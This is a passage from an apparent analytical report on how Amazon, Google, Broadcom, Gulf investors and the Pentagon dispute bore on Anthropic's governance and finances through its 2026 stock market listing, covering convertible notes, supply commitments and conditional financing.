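Amazon has two quicker options. It can sell some of its shares and convert notes to replace them, or it can waive the limit. If the notes were about to mature, it would have an overwhelming reason to do one or the other, because repayment would bring it only about $5 billion in cash, while the shares would be worth $128 billion at the offer price.

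Anthropic therefore cannot rely on the 12% limit to keep Amazon's stake small. If every note converted, the other stockholders' combined share of the company would fall by about a tenth, but their share of the votes would not change until Amazon sold some of its stock. The lack of a vote protects Anthropic from Amazon's influence much more than the limit does.

### The UK decision turned on Anthropic's size

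On 27 September 2024, the CMA decided that it could not investigate Amazon's partnership with Anthropic as a merger. It considered whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic but did not reach a conclusion.

It did not need one, because the partnership failed a separate test of size. Anthropic's UK sales did not exceed £70 million in its last financial year, and the CMA found no category of goods or services of which the two companies together supplied at least 25% in the UK. The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic* quotes Amazon welcoming the regulator's "lack of jurisdiction", a better description of the outcome than the headline's "clears".

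The decision disclosed that Amazon could consult with Anthropic's managers, advise them on significant business issues, and raise concerns with the company about such issues. The CMA blacked out some of the details. Amazon told the CMA that it had not acquired material influence, but the CMA wrote that rights like these could, in principle, contribute to a finding of material influence, as could a developer's dependence on a cloud company for computing power.

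The Competition and Markets Authority's *Summary of phase 1 decision* describes another right Amazon had. If control of Anthropic might change hands, Amazon had to be told first and given a certain period to make a counteroffer.

If a competitor of Amazon had offered to buy Anthropic, Amazon could not have blocked the sale. Anthropic's board could have turned down even a higher counteroffer from Amazon, because directors of a public benefit corporation need not sell to the highest bidder. But Amazon's right could have discouraged other buyers, who might not want to spend months preparing an offer that Amazon could then beat. Anthropic's trust also has a right to notice of large sales, but it has no money to make a competing bid. It is unclear whether Amazon's right survived the listing.

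Anthropic's UK revenue is now almost certainly above the £70 million threshold, so the ground for the 2024 decision no longer applies. Its total revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and even 1% of that would be several times the threshold. The CMA generally has four months to refer a completed deal for a full investigation, counted from the deal or from when the main facts come out, so it probably could not return to the 2023 investment. A later purchase or conversion might allow a new review, in which the CMA would have to answer the question it left open in 2024.

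### What Amazon received instead of control

Amazon's holding rose quickly in value during 2026, according to its quarterly reports. The last row of the table uses the offer price of $83 to value both the shares Amazon held and those its notes could convert into.

| Date | Stock | Notes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 March 2026 | $32.0 billion | $42.2 billion | $74.2 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $92.5 billion | $97.9 billion | $190.4 billion |
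| 30 September 2026 | $92.5 billion | $146.2 billion | $238.7 billion |
| Listing, at $83 a share | $160.7 billion | $128.5 billion | $289.2 billion |

The final total is about sixteen times the $18 billion that Amazon invested. Without the unconverted notes, the stake was worth almost nine times the investment.

Amazon reported $62.9 billion of gains on its private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from its Anthropic stock, according to Lichtenberg. It recorded $12.3 billion of this in the first quarter, when the Series G raised Anthropic's valuation. In the second quarter, its preferred stock rose by another $60.5 billion, of which only about $10 billion was new money.

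These reported gains leave out most of the increase in the notes' value. Amazon revalues the notes every quarter but records the change in other comprehensive income, which is separate from profit. The notes' $104 billion gain between March and September therefore did not add to Amazon's reported profit for those months.

The same notes had the opposite effect on Anthropic. Amazon held all of the outstanding notes, and the rise in what Anthropic owed on them accounted for $94.3 billion of its $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Each $1 increase in Anthropic's share price adds about $1.5 billion to the value of the rollover notes, so Amazon's decision to wait could continue to distort Anthropic's results.

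Amazon has not yet turned its Anthropic shares into cash. Liverance (2026) reported in *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion* that Amazon planned to keep the shares, and calculated that they made up about 5.5% of Amazon's market value. The gains show that an investor without a vote could do extremely well. They are weaker evidence that Amazon got a bargain in exchange for giving up control, because Anthropic's rising valuation also enriched early investors with votes.

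### How Amazon's terms compare with Google's

| | Amazon | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invested by the end of the listing | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
| Form of investment | Notes from 2023 to 2025, stock in 2026 | Mostly stock |
| Stake after the listing | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Ownership limit | 12%, on converting notes | 14.99% |
| Who can waive the limit | Amazon | Google |
| Votes | None | None |
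| Board seat or observer | None among the rights the CMA published | None, according to 2025 court filings |
| UK decision on influence | Not decided | No material influence |

The difference in form mainly affected the size of the stakes. Google agreed to spend a fixed $10 billion in the private sale, so a higher offer price meant fewer shares, and at $83 a share it received 120 million. Amazon's notes entitled it to a fixed number of shares, so a higher price made the notes more valuable. For $6.2 billion in principal, Amazon could claim about fifteen times as many shares as Google bought for $10 billion. Most of this advantage came from investing earlier, at prices agreed when Anthropic was worth far less.

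Amazon's known terms gave it somewhat more influence than Google's. Like Google, Amazon does not appear to have had a board observer, although the CMA blacked out part of its list of Amazon's rights. But Amazon could advise Anthropic's managers directly, and its right to make a counteroffer gave it a chance to prevent a competitor from acquiring the company. Both Amazon and Google also had supply contracts with Anthropic, which could matter more than any of these rights.

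Before the listing, the public knew different details about Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. Amazon names Anthropic in its quarterly reports and publishes the value of its holding, but its percentage did not become public until November 2026. Google's percentage became public in 2025, but Alphabet does not state what the stake is worth.

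## Supply contracts and conditional financing: influence that needs no vote

By the end of the listing, Google and Amazon had invested about $51 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $231 billion with them. Neither company can vote for Anthropic's directors, but both can enforce their contracts no matter who sits on the board. Some agreements also require Anthropic to meet conditions before it receives more money. A supplier could therefore influence Anthropic without owning voting shares, especially if Anthropic ran short of cash.

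### The FTC's study of cloud partnerships

In January 2024, the FTC ordered five companies to supply information about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. A year later, an FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), described rights that the cloud companies had obtained alongside their investments. To protect confidential information, the staff often wrote only that "at least one partnership" included a right, so it is hard to tell which rights applied to Anthropic.

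Executives of at least one cloud company could consult with or advise the AI developer, and at least one cloud company received advance notice of important decisions. According to the British decision of 2024, Amazon had both kinds of rights at Anthropic, since it could advise managers and Anthropic had to tell it first about a possible change of control. The staff may also have been referring to Microsoft.

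It is harder to tell which developers agreed to exclusivity terms. Microsoft was publicly OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, while Anthropic used both Amazon and Google. But at least one developer had to offer the same models through its partner's cloud as it sold directly, so it could not launch a new model on its own service first. If Anthropic accepted such a clause, it had less freedom to release a risky model in stages.

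The FTC staff named Anthropic when describing spending commitments that newspapers had already reported. In 2023, Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, as much as Amazon had promised to invest. It also committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google, which had invested or promised about $2.55 billion. The staff called this "circular spending" because the investor gets much of its money back as sales. One cloud company wrote internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

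Cloud companies also received information that an outside stockholder would not. At least one saw weekly revenue trends and customer numbers, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial data. A company can therefore learn some of what directors know without having a board seat or observer. Google and Amazon both sell access to Claude through their clouds, so they can see how much their customers use it, even if the stricter reporting terms applied only to OpenAI.

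Developers could not easily get out of these arrangements by moving to another cloud. Amazon offers its AI chips only in its own data centers, and the software that controls them does not work with other companies' chips. OpenAI was apparently still moving its systems to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the two companies announced their partnership.

The FTC staff found that cloud companies had used their consultation and notice rights to varying degrees, but did not say which companies had done so or assess whether anyone had broken the law. Their confidential evidence ended in September 2024. Anthropic's known commitments to Google and Amazon were about $7 billion then and are now more than thirty times as large.

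### Bills that do not fall with use

In September 2026, Reuters reported on a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, writes that, according to the draft, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade, and that about 80% of this was either non-cancellable or owed regardless of use. The final prospectus put all of Anthropic's commitments at about $900 billion.

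In early November, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reported that the minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft rose from $252.5 billion in the draft to $276.2 billion in an amended filing. The table combines these minimums with other large commitments from the September and October filings. Some amounts are estimates or maximums, so adding them together would give a misleading total.

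| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, cloud | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Amazon, cloud | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft, cloud | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | If Microsoft does the same; Anthropic can also cancel capacity never delivered |
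| Equipment leases linked to Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five years for the largest lease | No early exit reported |
| SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in early 2027 |
| Google's AI chips, from several providers | $125 billion to $150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Amount depends on delivery and deployment |

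Under the cloud contracts, Anthropic pays as suppliers deliver capacity, so a late data center delays the bill. But once the capacity exists, using less of it does not reduce the minimum payment. Anthropic wrote in the draft prospectus that "if our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference". If the minimum for some period were $17 billion and Anthropic used only $14 billion of capacity, it would owe Google another $3 billion, subject to adjustments. Zinner describes a similar term in Amazon's contract.

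These costs are large compared with Anthropic's sales. According to the research firm Sacra, computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was about $17 billion. Revenue has recently grown faster than the cost of capacity, which has improved Anthropic's margins over the past year. If sales fell, fixed payments would reduce those margins.

### What releases the conditional money

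Google, Amazon and AMD have agreed to invest more if Anthropic meets certain conditions, while Broadcom has agreed to accept debt instead of rent. The table shows how much of each commitment remained after the listing.

| Investor | Amount remaining | What releases it | If the condition fails | Blacked out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $10 billion | Revenue targets, and conditions in certain computing contracts with other companies | Google can defer money tied to revenue | Revenue targets |
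| Amazon | $15 billion | Milestones for computing capacity | Anthropic cannot draw the next $5 billion | Units of capacity |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Delivery and deployment of AMD's chips | AMD need not buy the next shares | No AMD financing contract among the October exhibits |
| Broadcom | $42 billion | Rent due on leased equipment | A default can limit the use of notes | Apparently the price per group of chips |

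Google tied $30 billion to revenue targets, and Anthropic has until December 2030 to request the last $10 billion. Google measures revenue over the previous twelve months, so one good month is not enough to meet a target. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets. According to Zinner, a missed target would let Google defer funding. He does not mention any right to reclaim earlier funding or receive votes.

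Google's other condition could be more troublesome because it ties Google's financing to Anthropic's contracts with other suppliers. A serious problem under one of those contracts might interrupt that funding when Anthropic needed it most. The published accounts do not identify the contracts.

Amazon releases its money in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. This gives Anthropic a reason to keep expanding on Amazon's cloud even if it would rather slow down.

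Amazon also has an unusual right to collect on its older notes. If they mature without converting into shares, it can subtract the debt from money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. If $2 billion of notes matured when Amazon owed Anthropic $1.5 billion, Amazon could keep the $1.5 billion and demand the remaining $500 million in cash. This would give it an advantage over other lenders if Anthropic could not pay everyone. But the notes are now worth far more as shares, so Amazon would use this right only if Anthropic's share price collapsed or the ownership limit prevented conversion.

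AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received AMD's chips and put them to use. AMD paid $2.5 billion in November, before the corresponding milestones were met, so meeting them will bring in no new cash. The remaining payments depend partly on when AMD delivers the chips, so its own delays could postpone them.

Rijo explains that federal rules let a company black out contract terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material to investors. Anthropic treated Google's revenue targets as immaterial, which suggests it did not expect missing one to matter much, although it also had a commercial reason to keep them secret. Outsiders cannot check how close the company is to missing a target.

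### Broadcom as lender and landlord

Broadcom helps design Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and leases equipment built around them to Anthropic. The largest lease runs for five years and costs $125.2 billion, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report based on the draft prospectus. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a fee each quarter. Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of these fees, about a third of the total, in notes instead of cash.

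Anthropic never receives cash for the notes, so it cannot use them to pay employees or other suppliers. But every dollar of rent it pays with a note leaves a dollar of cash for something else.

Notes issued in normal conditions carry 9% interest a year. The rate rises to 13% for notes issued in a "Breach Period", presumably when Anthropic or its subsidiary has broken certain terms. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it in cash, so Anthropic owes interest on the interest. After five years, $1 billion of rent would grow into a debt of about $1.56 billion at 9%, or $1.90 billion at 13%.

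The notes can convert into Anthropic shares, which would repay Broadcom by diluting other stockholders. Broadcom can also bring in another company to provide the financing, so Anthropic might owe money to a lender with which it has no other relationship.

A default would be much more serious than a higher interest rate. Certain missed payments or other breaches could make a substantial part of the lease due immediately. Anthropic could use the $42 billion of notes to help avoid a default, but its ability to pay with them could be limited after one. Broadcom is also protected by a restricted account into which Anthropic paid cash in April 2026 and may have to pay more.

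Anthropic's draft prospectus warned that Broadcom's roles as supplier and lender create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect access to computing power. Broadcom wants Anthropic to lease more equipment, but also to keep enough cash to repay its debts. Neither role gives Broadcom a financial reason to favor delaying a model's release.

Banks and investment firms have also lent money against Anthropic's future rent. In an earlier deal, investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the company repays its lenders from Anthropic's rent, and Broadcom backs $30 billion of the debt. On the day the prospectus became public, Broadcom announced in *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026)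 that another such company was due to buy Broadcom equipment for Anthropic with $63 billion of financing.

Broadcom supports the second deal by covering some of the risk that the equipment loses value. It could therefore lose heavily if Anthropic stopped paying, so it has good reason to renegotiate before forcing a default. Other lenders may have less reason to be patient, particularly where Broadcom's support protects them.

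### An example: a safety delay that misses a revenue target

In the earlier example, the board holds back a dangerous model for six months and gives up $5 billion in revenue. If Anthropic had expected to earn $82 billion over twelve months and needed $80 billion to draw Google's remaining $10 billion, the delay would reduce its revenue to $77 billion and it would miss the target. These figures are invented because the real targets are secret.

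Google could now defer its $10 billion, leaving Anthropic with $15 billion less cash than planned, three times the revenue it gave up. Anthropic would lose the $5 billion in revenue permanently but might receive Google's money later if it met the target before the agreement expired.

Holding back the model would not save much on computing. If the delay left $2 billion of Google's capacity idle and took Anthropic below its contracted minimum, Anthropic would still have to pay for the unused capacity. The delay would affect Amazon's financing only if it slowed Anthropic's progress towards the capacity milestones. AMD's financing would depend on AMD's chips. A missed revenue target is not known to count as a default under Broadcom's lease.

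Anthropic could easily afford to go without the missing $15 billion today. It had about $131 billion on hand before the listing and raised about $117 billion from it after fees, so the missing money would be about 6% of the total. Even with no revenue, Anthropic could pay the $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026 and still have most of its cash. If the true revenue target were $60 billion instead of $80 billion, the delay would not affect Google's financing.

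The same delay would be far more dangerous if Anthropic had already spent most of its reserves. Suppose it is 2030 and the company has only $10 billion in cash, with two years left on the $125.2 billion lease, and had been counting on Google's money to help pay its suppliers. Broadcom's notes would give it some time, since $42 billion in notes would cover more than six quarters of the lease at an average of $6.3 billion a quarter. But every note would add to its debt at 9% interest.

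If Anthropic had already used up the notes, it might miss a rent payment. If both remaining years of rent then became due, it would owe about $50 billion at once, five times its cash. Google might also withhold money if its financing were conditional on the lease. Anthropic would have to either ask its suppliers to waive their rights or find new investors quickly. Either group could ask for concessions such as higher prices, a board seat or a firm release date for the model.

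The directors would probably expect this when they first discussed the delay, so a revenue target could influence their decision even if Google never withheld any money. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would give the directors a strong defense against a stockholder's lawsuit, but the company would still have to pay rent. The trust could elect directors who favored caution, but those directors would inherit the same contracts.

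### How much leverage do the suppliers have?

Anthropic's strongest protection now is its cash. Before the listing, it could still obtain up to $40 billion from Google, Amazon and AMD if it met their conditions. Afterwards, up to $27.5 billion remained available, less than a quarter of what it had just raised. Its operations also brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. The listing thus greatly reduced the power these three investors could gain by withholding money.

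It did much less to reduce the power that comes from fixed bills. Anthropic's total commitments are more than three times its cash, so it depends on future revenue or further fundraising to meet them. Outside investors might become less willing to fund it if its growth slowed, which is also when it would be most likely to miss Google's targets.

Anthropic also spreads its work across several suppliers. It can use Google's TPUs, Amazon's own chips, and chips from Nvidia and AMD. The Next Web (2026) argued in April that this limits the harm from a shortage or price increase at any one chipmaker. If Google threatened to raise prices, Anthropic could send new work elsewhere.

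This helps more with prices than with existing debts. If Anthropic moved work from Google to Amazon, it would still owe Google the agreed minimum. Google and Broadcom also work together on TPUs, so they are not fully independent alternatives. Replacing a large supplier quickly might also be expensive. Anthropic attributed a fall in its third-quarter margin mainly to $5 billion of higher-cost, short-term computing capacity.

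Anthropic has more flexibility with SpaceXAI, because it can leave the contracts on 90 days' notice after their initial periods end in January and March 2027. It would be spending about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceXAI had delivered all the capacity, so leaving would save far more than Google could withhold. But SpaceXAI can cancel too, and Anthropic could lose that capacity at short notice. This may give SpaceXAI, without needing any shares, the most direct way of any supplier with a large contract to threaten Anthropic's computing power.

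The suppliers also need Anthropic. Reuters expected Anthropic to be Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would earn $42 billion in AI revenue from Anthropic that year, according to the technology journalist James. That would be more than a third of the $115 billion in AI chip revenue Broadcom projects for its 2027 financial year. Losing Anthropic would hurt Broadcom, so a threat to force Anthropic into default would not be very believable.

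Google would also lose money if it damaged Anthropic. Its Anthropic shares were worth about $147 billion at the offer price, so a 7% fall would cost it more on paper than the $10 billion it could defer. The internal document in which a cloud company noted that it could resell unused capacity described a much smaller risk. If Anthropic failed now, Google and Amazon might have to find other customers for more than $200 billion of computing services.

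Because of this mutual dependence, a supplier is unlikely to ruin Anthropic deliberately. But suppliers profit when Anthropic sells more and uses more computing power, so they have a reason to oppose a long delay for safety, even if they would never carry out a threat. A warning that further financing might arrive late could influence managers, and people outside the companies might not hear of it.

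There is no public evidence that any supplier has used its contractual rights to pressure Anthropic. This is only somewhat reassuring. Anthropic says it has beaten its revenue targets, and its cash has grown faster than its immediate bills, so Google has had little opportunity to use its right to defer money. Broadcom has had even less, because Anthropic did not expect to issue any of the notes before the listing, and deliveries under the $63 billion financing do not begin until 2027.

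## Two decisions under financial pressure: Gulf money in 2025 and the Pentagon dispute in 2026

Supply contracts are only one way for money to influence Anthropic without a vote. Investors can decide a matter themselves, by winning a vote or using a contractual right. They can also persuade managers who remain free to refuse. In other cases, managers may need capital so much that they choose whatever will attract it before any investor asks for anything. Non-voting shares and the trust's board seats mainly restrict investors' power to decide matters themselves.

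In two decisions, Anthropic weighed money against principles it had stated publicly. In July 2025, Dario Amodei told employees that the company would seek investment from Gulf states, which it had previously avoided. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, even though refusing put much of its revenue at risk.

### Amodei's case for taking Gulf money

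Amodei explained the decision to seek Gulf investment in a Slack message that WIRED obtained. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) dates the message to 20 July 2025. Amodei wrote that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" of capital, and that staying at the frontier of AI would be substantially harder without it. Investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion four months earlier.

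Amodei also pointed to competitors, describing a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained an advantage by getting closer to Gulf governments. Because the industry had not agreed to stay away, he wrote, Anthropic was "stuck with it as an individual company". Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, notes that a state-owned investment group from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was backing OpenAI's $500 billion data center project. In May, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Nvidia's chief executive had accompanied Donald Trump on a tour of the region, without anyone from Anthropic.

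This argument is partly persuasive. If Anthropic alone refused the money, Gulf rulers could still profit from AI by funding its competitors, and Anthropic would have less to spend on computing power. But the same reasoning would excuse almost any concession that a competitor made first.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, Amodei acknowledged that the decision would enrich "dictators", called this "a real downside" and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought it would be very hard to run a business on the principle that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success".

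The message marked a clear change from 2024, when Anthropic turned down Saudi money on national security grounds. In an essay that year, Amodei argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, partly so that authoritarian states could not overpower them. A UAE firm did buy Anthropic shares in 2024, but from the bankrupt exchange FTX, so the money did not go to Anthropic.

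Amodei's main safeguard was to keep the investments "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that Gulf states gained no leverage over the company. He doubted this would be enough. He wrote that an investor expected to join later rounds could acquire "soft power", which would make its other requests harder to resist. He also worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to some of those requests.

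### What Qatar and Abu Dhabi bought

About six weeks later, Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, as a significant investor in its Series F. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, followed in 2026. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), the conglomerate G42 and the state fund Mubadala founded MGX, and its chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser.

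| Date and round | Total raised | QIA | MGX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025, Series F | $13 billion | Significant investor | Not named |
| February 2026, Series G | $30 billion | Significant investor | One of five co-leaders |
| May 2026, Series H | $65 billion | Took part | Significant investor |
| November 2026, public offering | $93.5 billion | No reported purchase | Bought more shares |

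The table draws on the announcements of the three private rounds and on reports by Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news site, and Varghese (2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). Varghese writes that MGX held a stake before the Series G, but EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, called QIA the only known Middle Eastern backer until then. Both could be right if MGX's first purchase was not public.

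The size of QIA's stake is not public. MGX told Bloomberg that it had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion when Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading. A gain cannot exceed the value of the stake, so MGX must have owned at least 206 million shares, or about 1.5% of the company.

MGX probably invested billions of dollars or bought very early. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported, two days before Anthropic announced the Series G, that MGX was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars. Money invested in that round had roughly quadrupled by the first day of trading, so even a $900 million investment would have gained less than $3 billion.

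It is harder to tell whether these investments were "purely financial". No director is known to represent either fund, but it is unclear whether the preferred stock they bought in the private rounds carried votes. The shares MGX bought in the public offering do carry votes, since Anthropic sold only Class A stock there. If MGX owned 206 million shares and all of them had votes, it would have only about 1% of the general vote.

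The soft power that Amodei described is more plausible, because both funds invested again in later rounds. MGX could also take its money elsewhere, having backed both OpenAI and xAI, Musk's AI company. But Anthropic had many other investors to turn to, and there is no public evidence that either fund asked it for anything besides shares.

### Why the policy on Gulf money changed

The Gulf funds did not decide the matter. QIA was not yet a known investor in July 2025, and the UAE firm that bought shares from FTX had no obvious way to force a decision because Sam Bankman-Fried's stock had carried no vote. The funds may have lobbied Amodei privately, but his published remarks are about the size of their wealth and the conduct of Anthropic's competitors.

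The need for capital is by far the best explanation, since Amodei gave it himself. He had a reason to exaggerate that need, because he was defending an unpopular choice to his employees. But he was not writing for the public, and he admitted facts that embarrassed the company.

Anthropic could probably have completed the Series F without QIA, which was one of more than twenty significant investors. But Amodei was thinking about the $100 billion or more that the company might need later. That prospect was enough to change the company's policy, even though no Gulf investor had the votes to demand the change.

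### The Pentagon dispute, December 2025 to November 2026

Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to work with classified information, through a supply deal with Amazon's cloud. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to allow "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic asked for explicit exceptions for autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Defense officials called these exceptions unnecessary because such uses were already illegal. The two sides had been arguing since at least early December 2025, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*.

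On 26 February 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic could not comply, though it kept negotiating. The next day, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk. That same day, OpenAI and the Pentagon reached an agreement, which Altman said contained the same two prohibitions.

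The government then designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

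The disputed contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The designation threatened much more revenue, because Hegseth said government contractors would have to stop using Claude anywhere in their business. Anthropic replied that he had no authority over what contractors did outside their defense contracts.

Anthropic's revenue was running at $19 billion a year in early March, and about 80% of it came from business customers. If the designation drove away a tenth of that business revenue, Anthropic would lose about $1.5 billion a year, more than seven times the value of the contract.

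### What investors wanted

Investors mostly wanted Anthropic to settle with the Pentagon. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) drew on seven people familiar with the investors' talks with Anthropic's executives. The investors repeated their support for the company but wanted above all to avoid a ban covering every Pentagon contractor. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonized officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

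Amodei discussed the dispute with several major investors and partners, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq also contacted Anthropic's executives and talked to other investors about possible solutions. Other investors approached their contacts in the Trump administration.

Few of Anthropic's investors defended it in public. Albergotti reported that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up at a meeting with Hegseth. Some investors stayed silent for reasons other than disagreement with the company. One feared that speaking out would inflame the dispute, and another said Anthropic had asked them to keep quiet.

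A trade association whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI wrote to the Pentagon expressing concern about the use of such designations, but its letter did not name Anthropic. Amazon had reason to be careful because it sells computing services to the government as well as access to Claude, so it stood to lose from both a wide ban and a quarrel with Hegseth.

Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, spoke to six people who had invested in Anthropic and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it, but thought Anthropic had to be realistic about adversaries pursuing the same capabilities with fewer limits. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the company, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it did not help.

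These six were a small sample of Anthropic's roughly 270 investors, and one had recently sold. Mathews expected the largest investors to have more influence. Even so, the interviews suggest that investors did not all want Anthropic to give in. Some of those who spoke to Reuters thought Amodei could no longer risk being seen as capitulating, because this would alienate employees and the customers his stance had attracted.

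### What investors could have done

No investor had an obvious way to make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms. Stockholders do not normally vote on customer contracts. Even if the 61% clause was still in force and covered military contracts, it would have let Yasmin Razavi, the voting investors' director, delay a deal but not impose one.

Amazon had the right to advise Anthropic's managers, so Jassy could expect to be heard, though Amodei would probably have talked to the head of such a large cloud partner anyway. Whether Lightspeed and Iconiq owned voting shares is not public.

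A lawsuit was also unpromising. To sue, investors needed a 2% stake, worth $7.6 billion at the February valuation, and Anthropic's public-benefit status gave its directors a strong defense.

Investors' most useful power was to refuse to invest again. Reuters reported that Anthropic's future share sales, including its expected stock market listing, depended on continued growth in business revenue. But Anthropic had closed its $30 billion Series G on 12 February, two weeks before Hegseth's threat, so a refusal would not have hurt the company for some time.

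In May, Anthropic announced that Iconiq had co-led its $65 billion Series H and that Lightspeed and Amazon had also invested, with Lightspeed among the significant investors. All three had talked to Anthropic's leaders about the dispute, and they invested more while the company was still fighting the government.

### Did Anthropic change course?

Anthropic kept both restrictions. Amodei told investors on 3 March that the company would keep trying to find a solution with the Pentagon. It had been negotiating before they raised their concerns, so this was not a concession to them. In June, Axios described the dispute as unresolved. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic was still fighting the designation when it published its October prospectus, which listed the Pentagon among the risks to its business.

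Amodei did soften his tone. In a leaked memo to employees, he had called Altman's public statements "straight up lies". On 5 March, he apologized for the memo's tone and said he had written it within hours of a chaotic series of announcements, as Fortune (2026) reported. Investors had been complaining about his diplomacy that week and may have persuaded him to apologize. But the memo had also upset people who otherwise supported Anthropic, and their criticism could explain the apology just as well.

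Investors therefore did not decide the outcome. At most, they probably persuaded Amodei to be more polite. The need for capital gave Anthropic a reason to settle, but not a strong enough one. It had just raised $30 billion, and its annualized revenue had grown from $14 billion to $19 billion within weeks. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store after the Pentagon turned to OpenAI. Refusing was a serious risk, but it also brought in customers and helped Anthropic keep employees.

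Anthropic might have acted differently in the Pentagon dispute if it had been short of money. When it gave way on Gulf investment in July 2025, its most recent valuation was about a sixth of the one it would receive in February 2026. Alternatively, Amodei may have considered the harm from the Pentagon's demand worse than the harm from Gulf money. He thought Anthropic could take money from authoritarian governments if they gained no control over the company, but said it could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's demand. Two cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

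### The trust's unknown part

No published account of either decision describes any action by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees may have advised Amodei, objected privately or played no part. A dispute about autonomous weapons seems closer to the trust's purpose than most contracts, and Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, was already a trustee.

The directors the trust had elected were probably more involved. Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings were on the board in the summer of 2025 and presumably had a say on the Series F, but their votes are not public. By the time Hegseth threatened Anthropic, directors chosen by the trust held at least half of the occupied seats. They could have made it harder for Amodei to concede, but he showed no sign of wanting to.

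Both decisions are also unusual because they became public, one through a leak and the other because the government openly attacked Anthropic. If investors had quietly persuaded the company to drop a restriction or release a model sooner, outsiders might never have learned of it. The Pentagon dispute is weak evidence about such cases because the pressure came mainly from the government, while investors disagreed among themselves.

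Neither decision put the trust in conflict with Anthropic's leaders. Amodei argued for taking Gulf money and led the refusal in the Pentagon dispute, so neither decision tested whether the trust's directors could have overruled him.

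## The November 2026 listing: founders' votes, the trust's seats and public stockholders

Anthropic's leaders and its trustees have never clashed in public, so it is unclear who would win if they did. The stock market listing of 19 November 2026 changed the odds by giving the seven co-founders a majority of the general vote that new shares cannot dilute, while the trust kept its right to elect four of the seven directors. Investors gained shares they could sell but lost most of their remaining say. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never held extra votes before, and that the new votes were meant to help insulate them from pressure by outside stockholders.

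### Five classes of common stock

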